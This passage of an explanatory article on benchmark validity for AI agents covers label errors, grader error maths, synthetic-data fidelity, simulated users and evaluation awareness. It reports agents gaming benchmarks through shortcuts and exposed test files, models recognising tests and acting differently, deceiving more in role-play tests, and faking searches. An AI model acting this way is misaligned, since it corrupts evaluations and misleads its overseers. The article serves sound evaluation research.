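Some labels clearly contradict the policy. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard, describes answer keys that include cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling, and others with the wrong passenger details. *PolicyBank* (2026) also mentions audits that found labels that conflict with the policy documents. A reviewer can fix these errors by correcting the label.

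An item is harder to repair when the policy itself allows two answers. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench. The airline policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets passengers upgrade them to a higher cabin. It doesn't cover a passenger who upgrades first and then asks to change the flight. An agent could reasonably agree or refuse, but only one of those responses matches the label. Cao found that such gaps affected the results of seven airline tasks. The retail policy also had two gaps, but they didn't affect the results because the retail tools block the ambiguous actions.

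The gaps lowered some models' scores more than others'. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of its attempts on the unaffected airline tasks and 32.1% on the seven affected ones. The other two models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, dropped by only about five points. Cao's explanation is that GPT-5 most often looked for workarounds, while Kimi tended to refuse them. Excluding the seven tasks increases GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Seven tasks with four attempts each are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the results make it doubtful that an ambiguous policy lowers every model's score equally.

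Such gaps are especially awkward for a synthetic set, because a generator can turn one unclear clause into dozens of items with arbitrary labels. It is much cheaper to look for them in the policy before generating anything. Cao's method asks four questions of each clause:

- Does it cover the situation?
- Does it settle the edge cases?
- Does it combine clearly with the other clauses?
- Does it rely on something the policy never states?

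Cao found all 17 gaps this way, before looking at any agent's trajectories.

### When one model writes both the task and the label

A model that misreads a rule when writing a test item will usually misread it again when reviewing the item. Suppose it thinks the airline's rule on "wholly unflown trips" requires only the leg being cancelled to be unflown. It may then write a request to cancel a return leg after the outward flight, with a label that wrongly grants the refund. If the same model reviews the item, it will probably approve it. A reference solution based on the same misreading will also pass.

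*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors in benchmarks based on written policies. In some cases, the program that produced the reference answer and the program that replayed it had the same mistake, so replaying the answer couldn't expose it. A successful replay proves only that the item has a solution its grader accepts.

A better check compares the labels with the policy. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) gave a judge model the rules, the facts of a case and the label, and had it decide whether the label followed from the rules, contradicted them or went beyond them. The judge also listed the rules that the label needed. If the label no longer follows when those rules are removed, but still follows when random ones are removed, it probably depends on the policy. In one group of tasks, 59 of 60 labels followed from the rules. In another, about compliance, the written definitions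 were narrower than those used for the labels, which limited how high any agent could score.

This is more informative than the IBM study's consistency scores because it identifies the rules involved. But in both cases, a judge that has seen the label can find a justification for it, as *AppSci-Bench* acknowledges. It would be safer to have a second model or a person work out the answer from the policy before seeing the label, and then compare the two.

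### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025, published reports of faults in benchmarks, and their own experience of building them. The checklist has 43 items, according to ddkang's blog post about the project, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*.

The part on task validity covers tools, environment and implementation. Its checks include whether the environment is clean at the start of each task, whether the agent could access the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the tasks. The criteria for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. If the grader checks the end state, the label should include every state that a successful agent could reach, and the grader should also check for changes elsewhere. If the grader is a model, there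 should be evidence that it is accurate and consistent. The last part covers reporting, such as whether the makers disclose known faults and publish the score of an agent that does nothing.

The team applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults it found. Some faults inflated scores:

- The agent that did nothing, which passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, passed only 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed the whole database passed 40% and 9.6%.
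- On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could reach 100% without doing any of the work, because the test files weren't properly protected.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its random test inputs varied too little.

Other flaws lowered agents' scores. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed. The changes broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. Eight of the ten benchmarks had weaknesses in their design or implementation that their developers did not acknowledge.

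The two validity conditions are hard to separate in practice. The paper presents τ-bench's idle agent as a failure of task validity, but the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. Both views make sense, since the request may have been a poor test of whether the agent knows the rules, or the grader may have been wrong to accept silence as a refusal. Either way, the fix is a label that requires the agent to explain the refusal.

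The team also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. For one kind of attack, the grader counted a success whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. A second fault let agents pass by contacting a server directly from inside the test network. The team noticed it because agents passed in every trial run, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

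### Reordered leaderboards and later repairs

On SWE-bench, better tests changed rankings as well as scores. *UTBoost* (2025) presents a system that writes extra tests, along with repairs to the program that reads the test logs. The extra tests and repairs exposed 176 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. They also revealed 26 Verified problems with weak tests that an earlier review by 93 engineers had missed. The corrections affected about 41% of the entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24% on Verified. Zhu and colleagues put the average inflation of scores at only around 2%, so the rankings changed mostly because the agents' scores were close together.

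*SWE-ABS* (2026) went further by generating plausible but wrong patches and then writing tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 Verified problems and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, the leader fell to fifth place, and all of the top 30 changed rank. But extra tests can also reject correct patches, and they are an improvement only if those patches still pass. OpenAI found tests that rejected correct solutions in 35.5% of the hard problems it audited.

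Maintainers have since repaired many of the faults. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026, with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to Cao, Sierra revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with ambiguous labels, but did not change the policy text. The labels now mark the upgrade-then-change route as allowed in one task and forbidden in another, with special instructions to the simulated passenger in each. Any new task on the same clause will again raise the question of whether the route is allowed. Princeton's leaderboard dropped the faulty tasks instead. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, and the clean version keeps the other 26.

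Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, shows how much repairs can matter to the hardest tasks. Its maintainers changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that no task remained unsolved afterwards. In version 4.0, they fixed 19 more and introduced version numbers that let users see when old results no longer count.

Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily help. When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are too flawed to use.

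### Passing without the capability

A score can mislead even when the grader judges the result correctly, because the agent may have reached that result without needing the skill under test. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the missing property *protocol validity*, which means that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the whole protocol, including the files, tools and feedback available to the agent, made that capability necessary for success. This extends the "only if" half of task validity from the task itself to everything around it.

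Shao and colleagues' audit looks for three links in a trajectory: the protocol exposed something that helps the score, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A score isn't misleading if the agent opened a file containing the answers but ignored them, but it is if an empty submission got full marks, which they found in one case. In five cases, they also had a score for the same task without the shortcut, and the difference between the two scores ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

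The team examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and found problems supported by evidence in 0% to 67% of each benchmark's trajectories. For five benchmarks, the team had picked out suspicious trajectories beforehand, so those rates don't estimate how common problems are. The highest rate came from Frontier Science, whose questions derive from published papers. In 331 of 494 passing attempts, the evidence showed that the agent took a shortcut, usually by finding the paper and copying its solution. The score would be a fair measure of how well an agent with web access answers such questions, but a poor measure of how well it can derive the answers.

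A program that generates test items can accidentally include patterns that reveal the answers. In one experiment, the task was to work out from a table of data which variables cause which others, and the generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, and nothing in its code looked improper. The airline's set would have a similar flaw if its template always gave forbidden requests a higher booking number. Test designers can remove many of these patterns by shuffling such details and checking whether a simple program can guess the label from them.

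### What grading errors do to a comparison

Let *p* be an agent's true pass rate. Let *a* be the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, and *b* the false-fail rate, the share of successful attempts that it fails. (Here *b* stands for this rate alone, not for the whole error of a synthetic set.) The observed pass rate is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*).

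If the grader makes errors at the same rates for models A and B, the first *a* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the observed gap is

(*p*A − *p*B)(1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15, the factor is 0.75, so a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 7.5. The better model still comes first, but its lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

Unequal error rates can do worse than that. Keep *a* at 0.10 for both models. Model A truly passes 70% of the items, but the grader fails 15% of its good attempts, perhaps because it likes to find unusual routes. Model B truly passes 65%, and the grader fails only 5% of its good attempts. The observed scores are

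- A: 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 62.5%
- B: 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 65.25%.

The weaker model scores almost three points higher. With these numbers, the order flips once A's false-fail rate passes about 11%, so a six-point difference between the two rates is enough to change the ranking.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and compared its verdicts with those of experts for six models on 70 tasks. The overall agreement was 95.5%, higher than for any of the four benchmarks they had audited. The experts found five of the models nearly tied, with 64 to 66 successes each, but the grader gave them between 58 and 66. It accepted all 66 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful attempts but rejected six of GPT-4o-mini's 64, which widened the gap between them from two tasks to eight. The counts are small, but they show that a grader with high overall agreement can still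 distort a comparison between models.

The false-fail rate can also depend on how closely a model follows its instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR in which agents were instructed to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Prior exposure to the material also affects the rate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

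The share of wrong labels is not enough to correct a benchmark's scores, because the correction also depends on how many errors are false passes and how many are false fails. Zhu and colleagues use the example of BIRD, a benchmark of database queries in which 11.65% of a checked sample of reference answers were wrong. The leading system scored 74.9%. If 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are wrong verdicts, as their formula assumes, its true rate is about 69%. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of good answers and 11.65% of bad ones, the true rate is about 82%. Choosing between these estimates requires someone to check actual attempts and count false passes and false fails separately.

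### A procedure for checking a set

The following checks cover most of the faults described above, and a small team can carry them out in order.

1. Run a reference solution on every item. It must pass.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. It must fail every item, including those where the right outcome is to refuse.
3. Have two people label a sample of trajectories independently, before they see the label or the grader's verdict.
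4. Resolve their disagreements, and keep a count of them.
5. Compare the grader, including any model judge, with the resolved labels. Count false passes and false fails for each model in the comparison.

The first two steps are easy enough to repeat after every change. A failing reference solution suggests that the task or the grader is broken. According to Anthropic, when no capable model passes a task in a hundred attempts, the cause is more often a faulty task than a weak agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. One grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the grading repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

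Human review takes longer but is feasible. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 89 hours for 496 trajectories, or about 11 minutes each, so 50 items would take around nine hours. In *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of agent trajectories, two reviewers checked each trajectory and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. Few of the safe or unsafe verdicts changed, but among the trajectories that stayed unsafe, the reviewers made 165 corrections to the finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of failure. A test set used only to measure an overall pass rate could therefore need less checking than one used to diagnose why agents fail.

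The count of disagreements shows how clear the items are, but raw agreement can flatter. If two reviewers each pass nearly everything, they will agree most of the time without reading closely. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e),

where *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e the agreement expected if the reviewers passed items independently at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

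Suppose two reviewers label 100 of the airline agent's trajectories. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and they split on the other 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80%, but each passes 70%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Now suppose a second pair both pass 85, both fail 5, and split evenly on the other 10. Agreement rises to 90%, but chance agreement rises to 82%, so kappa falls to about 0.44. The second pair agrees more often, but their labels give less evidence that they can recognise a failure. Because kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures, it is best to report it with the four counts behind it.

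### How accurate are model judges?

In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, neither programmed checks nor model judges agreed consistently better with experts. Disagreement with experts was 9.8% for τ²-bench retail and 20% for BFCL v4, which both rely mainly on programmed checks. It was 13.5% for MCP-Atlas and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which rely on model judges. The tasks and agents also differed, so these figures apply to the benchmarks as audited, not to the two kinds of grader in general.

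LiveMCPBench's judge also wrote new criteria for every task on each run, so some runs could be graded more strictly than others. Over 23 full runs of the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the agent, which also behaved differently each time. Grading one fixed set of trajectories repeatedly would show how much comes from the judge.

A judge that answers a precise question about selected pieces of evidence can raise few false alarms and still miss many real cases. Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 53 trajectories from Frontier Science. The judge flagged 31 trajectories as copying a published solution, and 29 of those flags were correct, but it missed 9 of the 38 real cases. These counts give a kappa of about 0.55. On another benchmark, the judge matched all 21 human labels. A judge that makes such errors is useful for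 finding examples but will probably undercount them.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests a similar tendency when models review test items. Agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 27.4% being marked as broken. When five engineers reviewed each task, they marked 34.1% as broken. The biggest difference was over tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A team that relies on models alone to clean its test set will probably miss some false passes.

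Tool-Veritas limits the effect of a model judge's mistakes by using programs to check the facts first. The model judges only what programs can't, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, and it can't overrule a failed check. In 420 comparisons with experts, this design produced 19 false fails and no false passes. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each line of a rubric and allowing it to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing. The airline could then send the unknown cases to a person, along with a random sample of the cases the judge did grade.

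## Do artificial items resemble real use, and do agents behave the same on them?

An item can have a correct label and a reliable grader and still be unlike anything a passenger would ask. A score on such items predicts performance in real use only if the agent does equally well on real requests. It may not, because real requests can be harder, or because the agent can recognise an artificial item as a test and behave differently.

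### Measuring the resemblance

SynAE, a framework from Wang and colleagues, compares a synthetic set of trajectories with a real one. It scores the synthetic set on validity (whether the tool calls and final outputs carry out the instructions), fidelity to the real data, and diversity (how much the items differ).

The validity rate is the share of tool-call sequences and outputs that a judge accepts. The default judge is Mistral-7B, a small language model. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.61 on 100 synthetic conversations.

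Most of the measures concern fidelity. For tool calls, *tool-usage match* is the total variation distance between the two sets' patterns of tool use:

TV = ½ Σ |ω(*f*) − ω′(*f*)|,

where ω(*f*) is the share of calls that go to tool *f* in the real data, ω′(*f*) is its share in the synthetic data, and the sum runs over all tools. Suppose real airline conversations split their calls 50/30/20 between looking up bookings, searching for seats and changing flights, and the synthetic ones split them 40/20/40. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no tools in common). Other measures compare the number of calls per item and which tool tends to follow which.

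For text, SynAE turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Nearest-neighbour precision* is the share of synthetic items that are at least as close to some real item as that item's *k*-th nearest real neighbour is. *Nearest-neighbour recall* swaps the two sets, so it is the share of real items that lie similarly close to a synthetic one. Precision falls when synthetic items are unrealistic, and recall falls when they miss parts of the real set. When Wang and colleagues built a set from 200 copies of one real instruction, precision was 1.0 and recall was 0.005, or one item in 200.

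SynAE also runs agents on both sets. It compares their success rates and checks whether the agents finish in the same order.

Diversity has two measures. *Attribute diversity* requires someone to name the categories that matter. It is the entropy

AD = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of items in category *i*. An even spread over the 48 cells of the airline's grid gives log 48, or about 3.87. The lopsided generator described earlier, which favoured three rules and cooperative passengers, would average about 3.19, the same as an even spread over only 24 cells.

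The *Vendi score* needs no categories. It starts from a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of the *m* items, with 1 for identical items. If λ₁, …, λₘ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*m*, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

This score is roughly the number of distinct items in the set. It is 1 if all *m* items are identical and *m* if no two have anything in common. A set of 50 items made up of ten unrelated conversations, each repeated five times, would score 10.

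### What happened when the data got worse

To test the measures, Wang and colleagues damaged three datasets in controlled ways. T1 has 225 conversations about tourist attractions, BFCL has 200 function-calling tasks with several turns, and ACP has 260 yes-or-no questions about planning. In one experiment, they masked some of the words and had a language model fill in the blanks. In another, they replaced part of the dataset with copies of a single conversation. These are some of the results for T1.

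| Change | Precision (outputs) | Recall (outputs) | Vendi score (instructions) | Attribute diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 4.26 |
| 10% masked | 0.64 | 0.93 | 10.8 | 4.21 |
| 90% masked | 0.24 | 0.69 | 25.0 | 2.55 |
| 10% copies | 0.98 | 0.82 | 9.2 | 4.06 |
| 90% copies | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that masking lowers fidelity but raises diversity, while duplication lowers both. Whether masking raises diversity depends on the measure. The Vendi score rose because the model invented new wording, but attribute diversity, which counts combinations of city and attraction type, fell sharply. On ACP, the Vendi score stayed at 10.8 up to 90% masking. An airline that tracked only the Vendi score might end up with simulated passengers who vary their wording more but ask about fewer rules.

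Measures of fidelity also disagreed, so no single measure was enough to describe the quality of a set. When the team generated T1 conversations from three fixed examples instead of one, precision for the outputs rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but recall fell from 0.31 to 0.27. Vocabulary overlap with the real data rose steadily as the team added examples, so by that measure alone the data would have seemed to keep improving.

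Synthetic data could lower one agent's score sharply and leave another's unchanged. The team generated two synthetic versions of T1 with NVIDIA NeMo, a commercial tool for synthetic data, using a Nemotron model. One agent scored 100% on the original data and on both synthetic versions. Another scored 96% on the original, 64% on the synthetic version generated with little randomness, and 30% on the one generated with more. The error from artificial items (*b* in the first section) was therefore zero for the first agent and up to 66 points for the second. Faulty reference answers may account for some of that drop.

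These experiments provide limited evidence about real use. The "real" data were benchmarks, so high fidelity meant resembling a benchmark. The three agents ran on small models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a random ranking of three agents matches the true one a sixth of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model also wrote the reference tool calls and outputs for the masked and duplicated sets, so the team graded the agent running on that model partly against the model's own answers.

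### Repairing a lopsided set

SynAE is probably most useful for finding flaws in a test set. In a case study, Wang and colleagues removed 90% of the T1 conversations about four kinds of attraction, including sport and food, and then tried to restore the balance.

Their quick fix was to relabel existing conversations, for example by changing "art attractions in Canada" to "sporting attractions in Canada". This improved diversity but broke some conversations, because the agent's next line might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. They then used NeMo to generate new conversations with three different models.

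| Version of the set | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o-mini came close to the original data's diversity score of 0.72, with little loss of fidelity. Each figure is an average of several rescaled measures, and Wang and colleagues concede that this may not be the most meaningful way to combine them. The validity column is the easiest to interpret. It shows that relabelling would have left almost a fifth of the set with tool calls or outputs that didn't fit the request.

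### Which differences affect the score?

Some differences between synthetic and real requests may not affect how an agent behaves. To find out which ones do, researchers have to change one feature of a request and keep the task the same. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did this for coding in *RealSWE*. They found that 88% of real requests to coding agents contain little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They then rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems to contain as little information as real requests do, keeping the code and the tests the same.

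All seven models did worse, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and 6.4 on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it led the third-placed model by only half a point, so this change in ranking is weak evidence.

Tests with four of the models help explain the drop. Casual wording had no consistent effect when the information stayed the same, and leaving out the reproduction steps and details of the user's system made little difference to bug fixes. But leaving out the behavior the user expected lowered scores by 8 points. Removing the facts that real users forget to mention may therefore do more to make generated requests realistic than making them sound natural.

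Even when each request in a test set is realistic, the conversation around it may not be. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) reports on 4,782 sessions collected from JetBrains programming tools. In the third of sessions that had at least three user messages, people moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and running things, whereas a benchmark item usually asks for one fix. Three public collections of coding conversations also differed markedly from one another. Slinko and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single mix of tasks is realistic for every purpose, and that a benchmark should name the use it imitates.

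Another problem with customer-service tests is that a model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the same role on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of resemblance to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The people in the study were also playing a part from written instructions, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be wider.

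*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult retail tasks and understated it on hard ones. Using a different model to play the customer changed the success rate by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Because the error varies in these ways, an airline couldn't correct its score by subtracting a fixed number of points.

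### How often do models recognise a test?

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It reports AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The paper built on the method of a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

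These figures depend on which questions researchers ask and which transcripts they show. A question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another, so the team chose up to five questions separately for each model. Every judge also found real transcripts more realistic when Claude models had written them. On average, the judges classed 41% of these as tests, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. A ranking of models by awareness can therefore change depending on which models wrote the real transcripts.

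An OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), found a starker contrast when GPT-5.2 classified its own trajectories. The model labelled 98.9 to 100% of trajectories from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised OpenAI's private tests as readily as public ones, so keeping items secret doesn't make them look real. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

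A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also search models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. How often these appear depends on the items. Williams and colleagues found them in 1.2 to 26.8% of trajectories from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Training can increase the rate. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that it rose from 2% early in one training run to 20.6% late in the same run.

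A low rate of such remarks is only weak evidence that a model doesn't recognise tests, because it can recognise one without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to six models. In all six, the probes distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

### Do they act differently because of it?

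Recognizing a test doesn't distort a model's score if the model behaves the same either way. If the airline's agent refuses a forbidden refund only because it has inferred that the passenger is fake, its score is too high. A score can also be too low if the model breaks a rule because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

Comparing a model's behaviour on obvious tests with its behaviour on realistic ones can't isolate the effect of recognising a test, because the tasks usually differ too. Better experiments keep the item fixed and change the model's belief about whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of these, and their results conflict. Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal activations to strengthen or weaken the sense of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but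 the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues inserted or deleted remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, which changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most.

Part of the disagreement may be about what these edits do. Deleting the sentence "this looks like a test" may not remove the recognition behind it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate things to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and changing behaviour in open models, but it studied the behaviour in depth in just one of them.

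Awareness of being tested changes some models' behaviour on some tests, but a high recognition rate doesn't measure how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Rewriting items to look real

If format gives a test away, an obvious remedy is to change the format. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried this on 371 role-play scenarios that tempt a model to deceive someone. They proceeded as follows:

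1. A linear probe trained on Llama 3.3 70B scored how much each prompt resembled real use.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more conversational versions of the prompt.
3. The team kept the version with the highest score, or the original if none improved on it.
4. Six models answered both the original and the chosen version, and a panel of judge models labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

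Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average. They dropped from 205 to 97 for Claude 4.1 Opus but barely changed for GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest model. The team concludes that the models are aware of evaluations and more likely to deceive when they think they are being tested.

The printed examples suggest a simpler explanation, that rewriting the prompts changed the task. One original prompt tells the model to play an employee who missed a deadline and has a motive to lie, because the manager is asking why and the employee wants to avoid blame. In the rewritten version, a person who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and the model advises honesty. A model could easily answer these two prompts differently even if it did not recognize either one as a test.

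The rewriting also left most items looking like tests. By the probe's threshold, the share that looked like real use rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. A cleaner experiment would vary task and style separately, with role-play and advice items each written in both a formal and a conversational style. Comparing the styles within each task would then show the effect of the cues.

### Building tests from real conversations

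The alternative is to start from real conversations, which leaves less to disguise. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the team compared these rates with the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

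GPT-5.2 labeled these simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. The study's three measures of awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in production.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods measured. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

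The simulation's worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages were real and the model was the same, any remaining difference came from the software around the model. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect reproduction of the production environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

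Agents depend on tools far more than chatbots do, but an unreleased agent can't safely repeat a real user's actions on live systems, so another model has to imitate the tools' responses. In tests on coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues gave the simulating model the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a second model was shown one real and one simulated continuation, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

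Few outsiders have production conversations, so the team repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, at least for chat with little tool use.

### From chosen scenarios to a rate in use

Even if every item were perfectly realistic, the failure rate on a test set would differ from the rate in use, because test writers deliberately include more of the difficult situations. The rate in use is

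Σ *w*ₛ*r*ₛ,

where *r*ₛ is the agent's failure rate in situation *s* and *w*ₛ is how often that situation occurs. A plain average over the test set uses the set's own proportions as the weights. Here is an invented example with two models for the airline's agent.

| Situation | Share of test set | Share of real requests | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request that the rules allow | 20% | 97% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
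| Passenger argues for a forbidden refund | 40% | 2.5% | 20% | 10% |
| Caller asks for a spouse's itinerary | 40% | 0.5% | 40% | 20% |

On the test set, the failure rates are

- A: 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 24.1%
- B: 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.3%.

With the real proportions as weights, they are

- A: 0.97 × 0.5% + 0.025 × 20% + 0.005 × 40% ≈ 1.2%
- B: 0.97 × 1.5% + 0.025 × 10% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 1.8%.

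A's failure rate on the test set is twenty times its rate in real use. The models' ranking also reverses, since B fails half as often as A on the test set but about 50% more often in use. The airline might still prefer B if disclosing an itinerary to the wrong person does far more harm than bungling a routine request, but it would have to make that judgment explicit by weighting failures according to how much harm they do.

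Reweighting needs good estimates of the failure rate in ordinary situations, which a set built around difficult ones rarely provides. Routine requests account for about four-fifths of B's failures in use. A failure rate of 1.5% means about one failure in 67 attempts, so a set with 20 routine items would probably show none. The airline also has to know how common each situation is in real use. It can get this from its logs once the agent is running, but has to guess before launch.

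The correction adjusts only the mix of situations. If the agent treats simulated passengers better than real ones, each *r*ₛ is wrong, and so is the weighted total. A situation missing from the set contributes nothing to the total, however often it occurs in real use.

A representative sample of real conversations automatically has the right weights, but it is likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the excess, which is the same calculation as the airline's.

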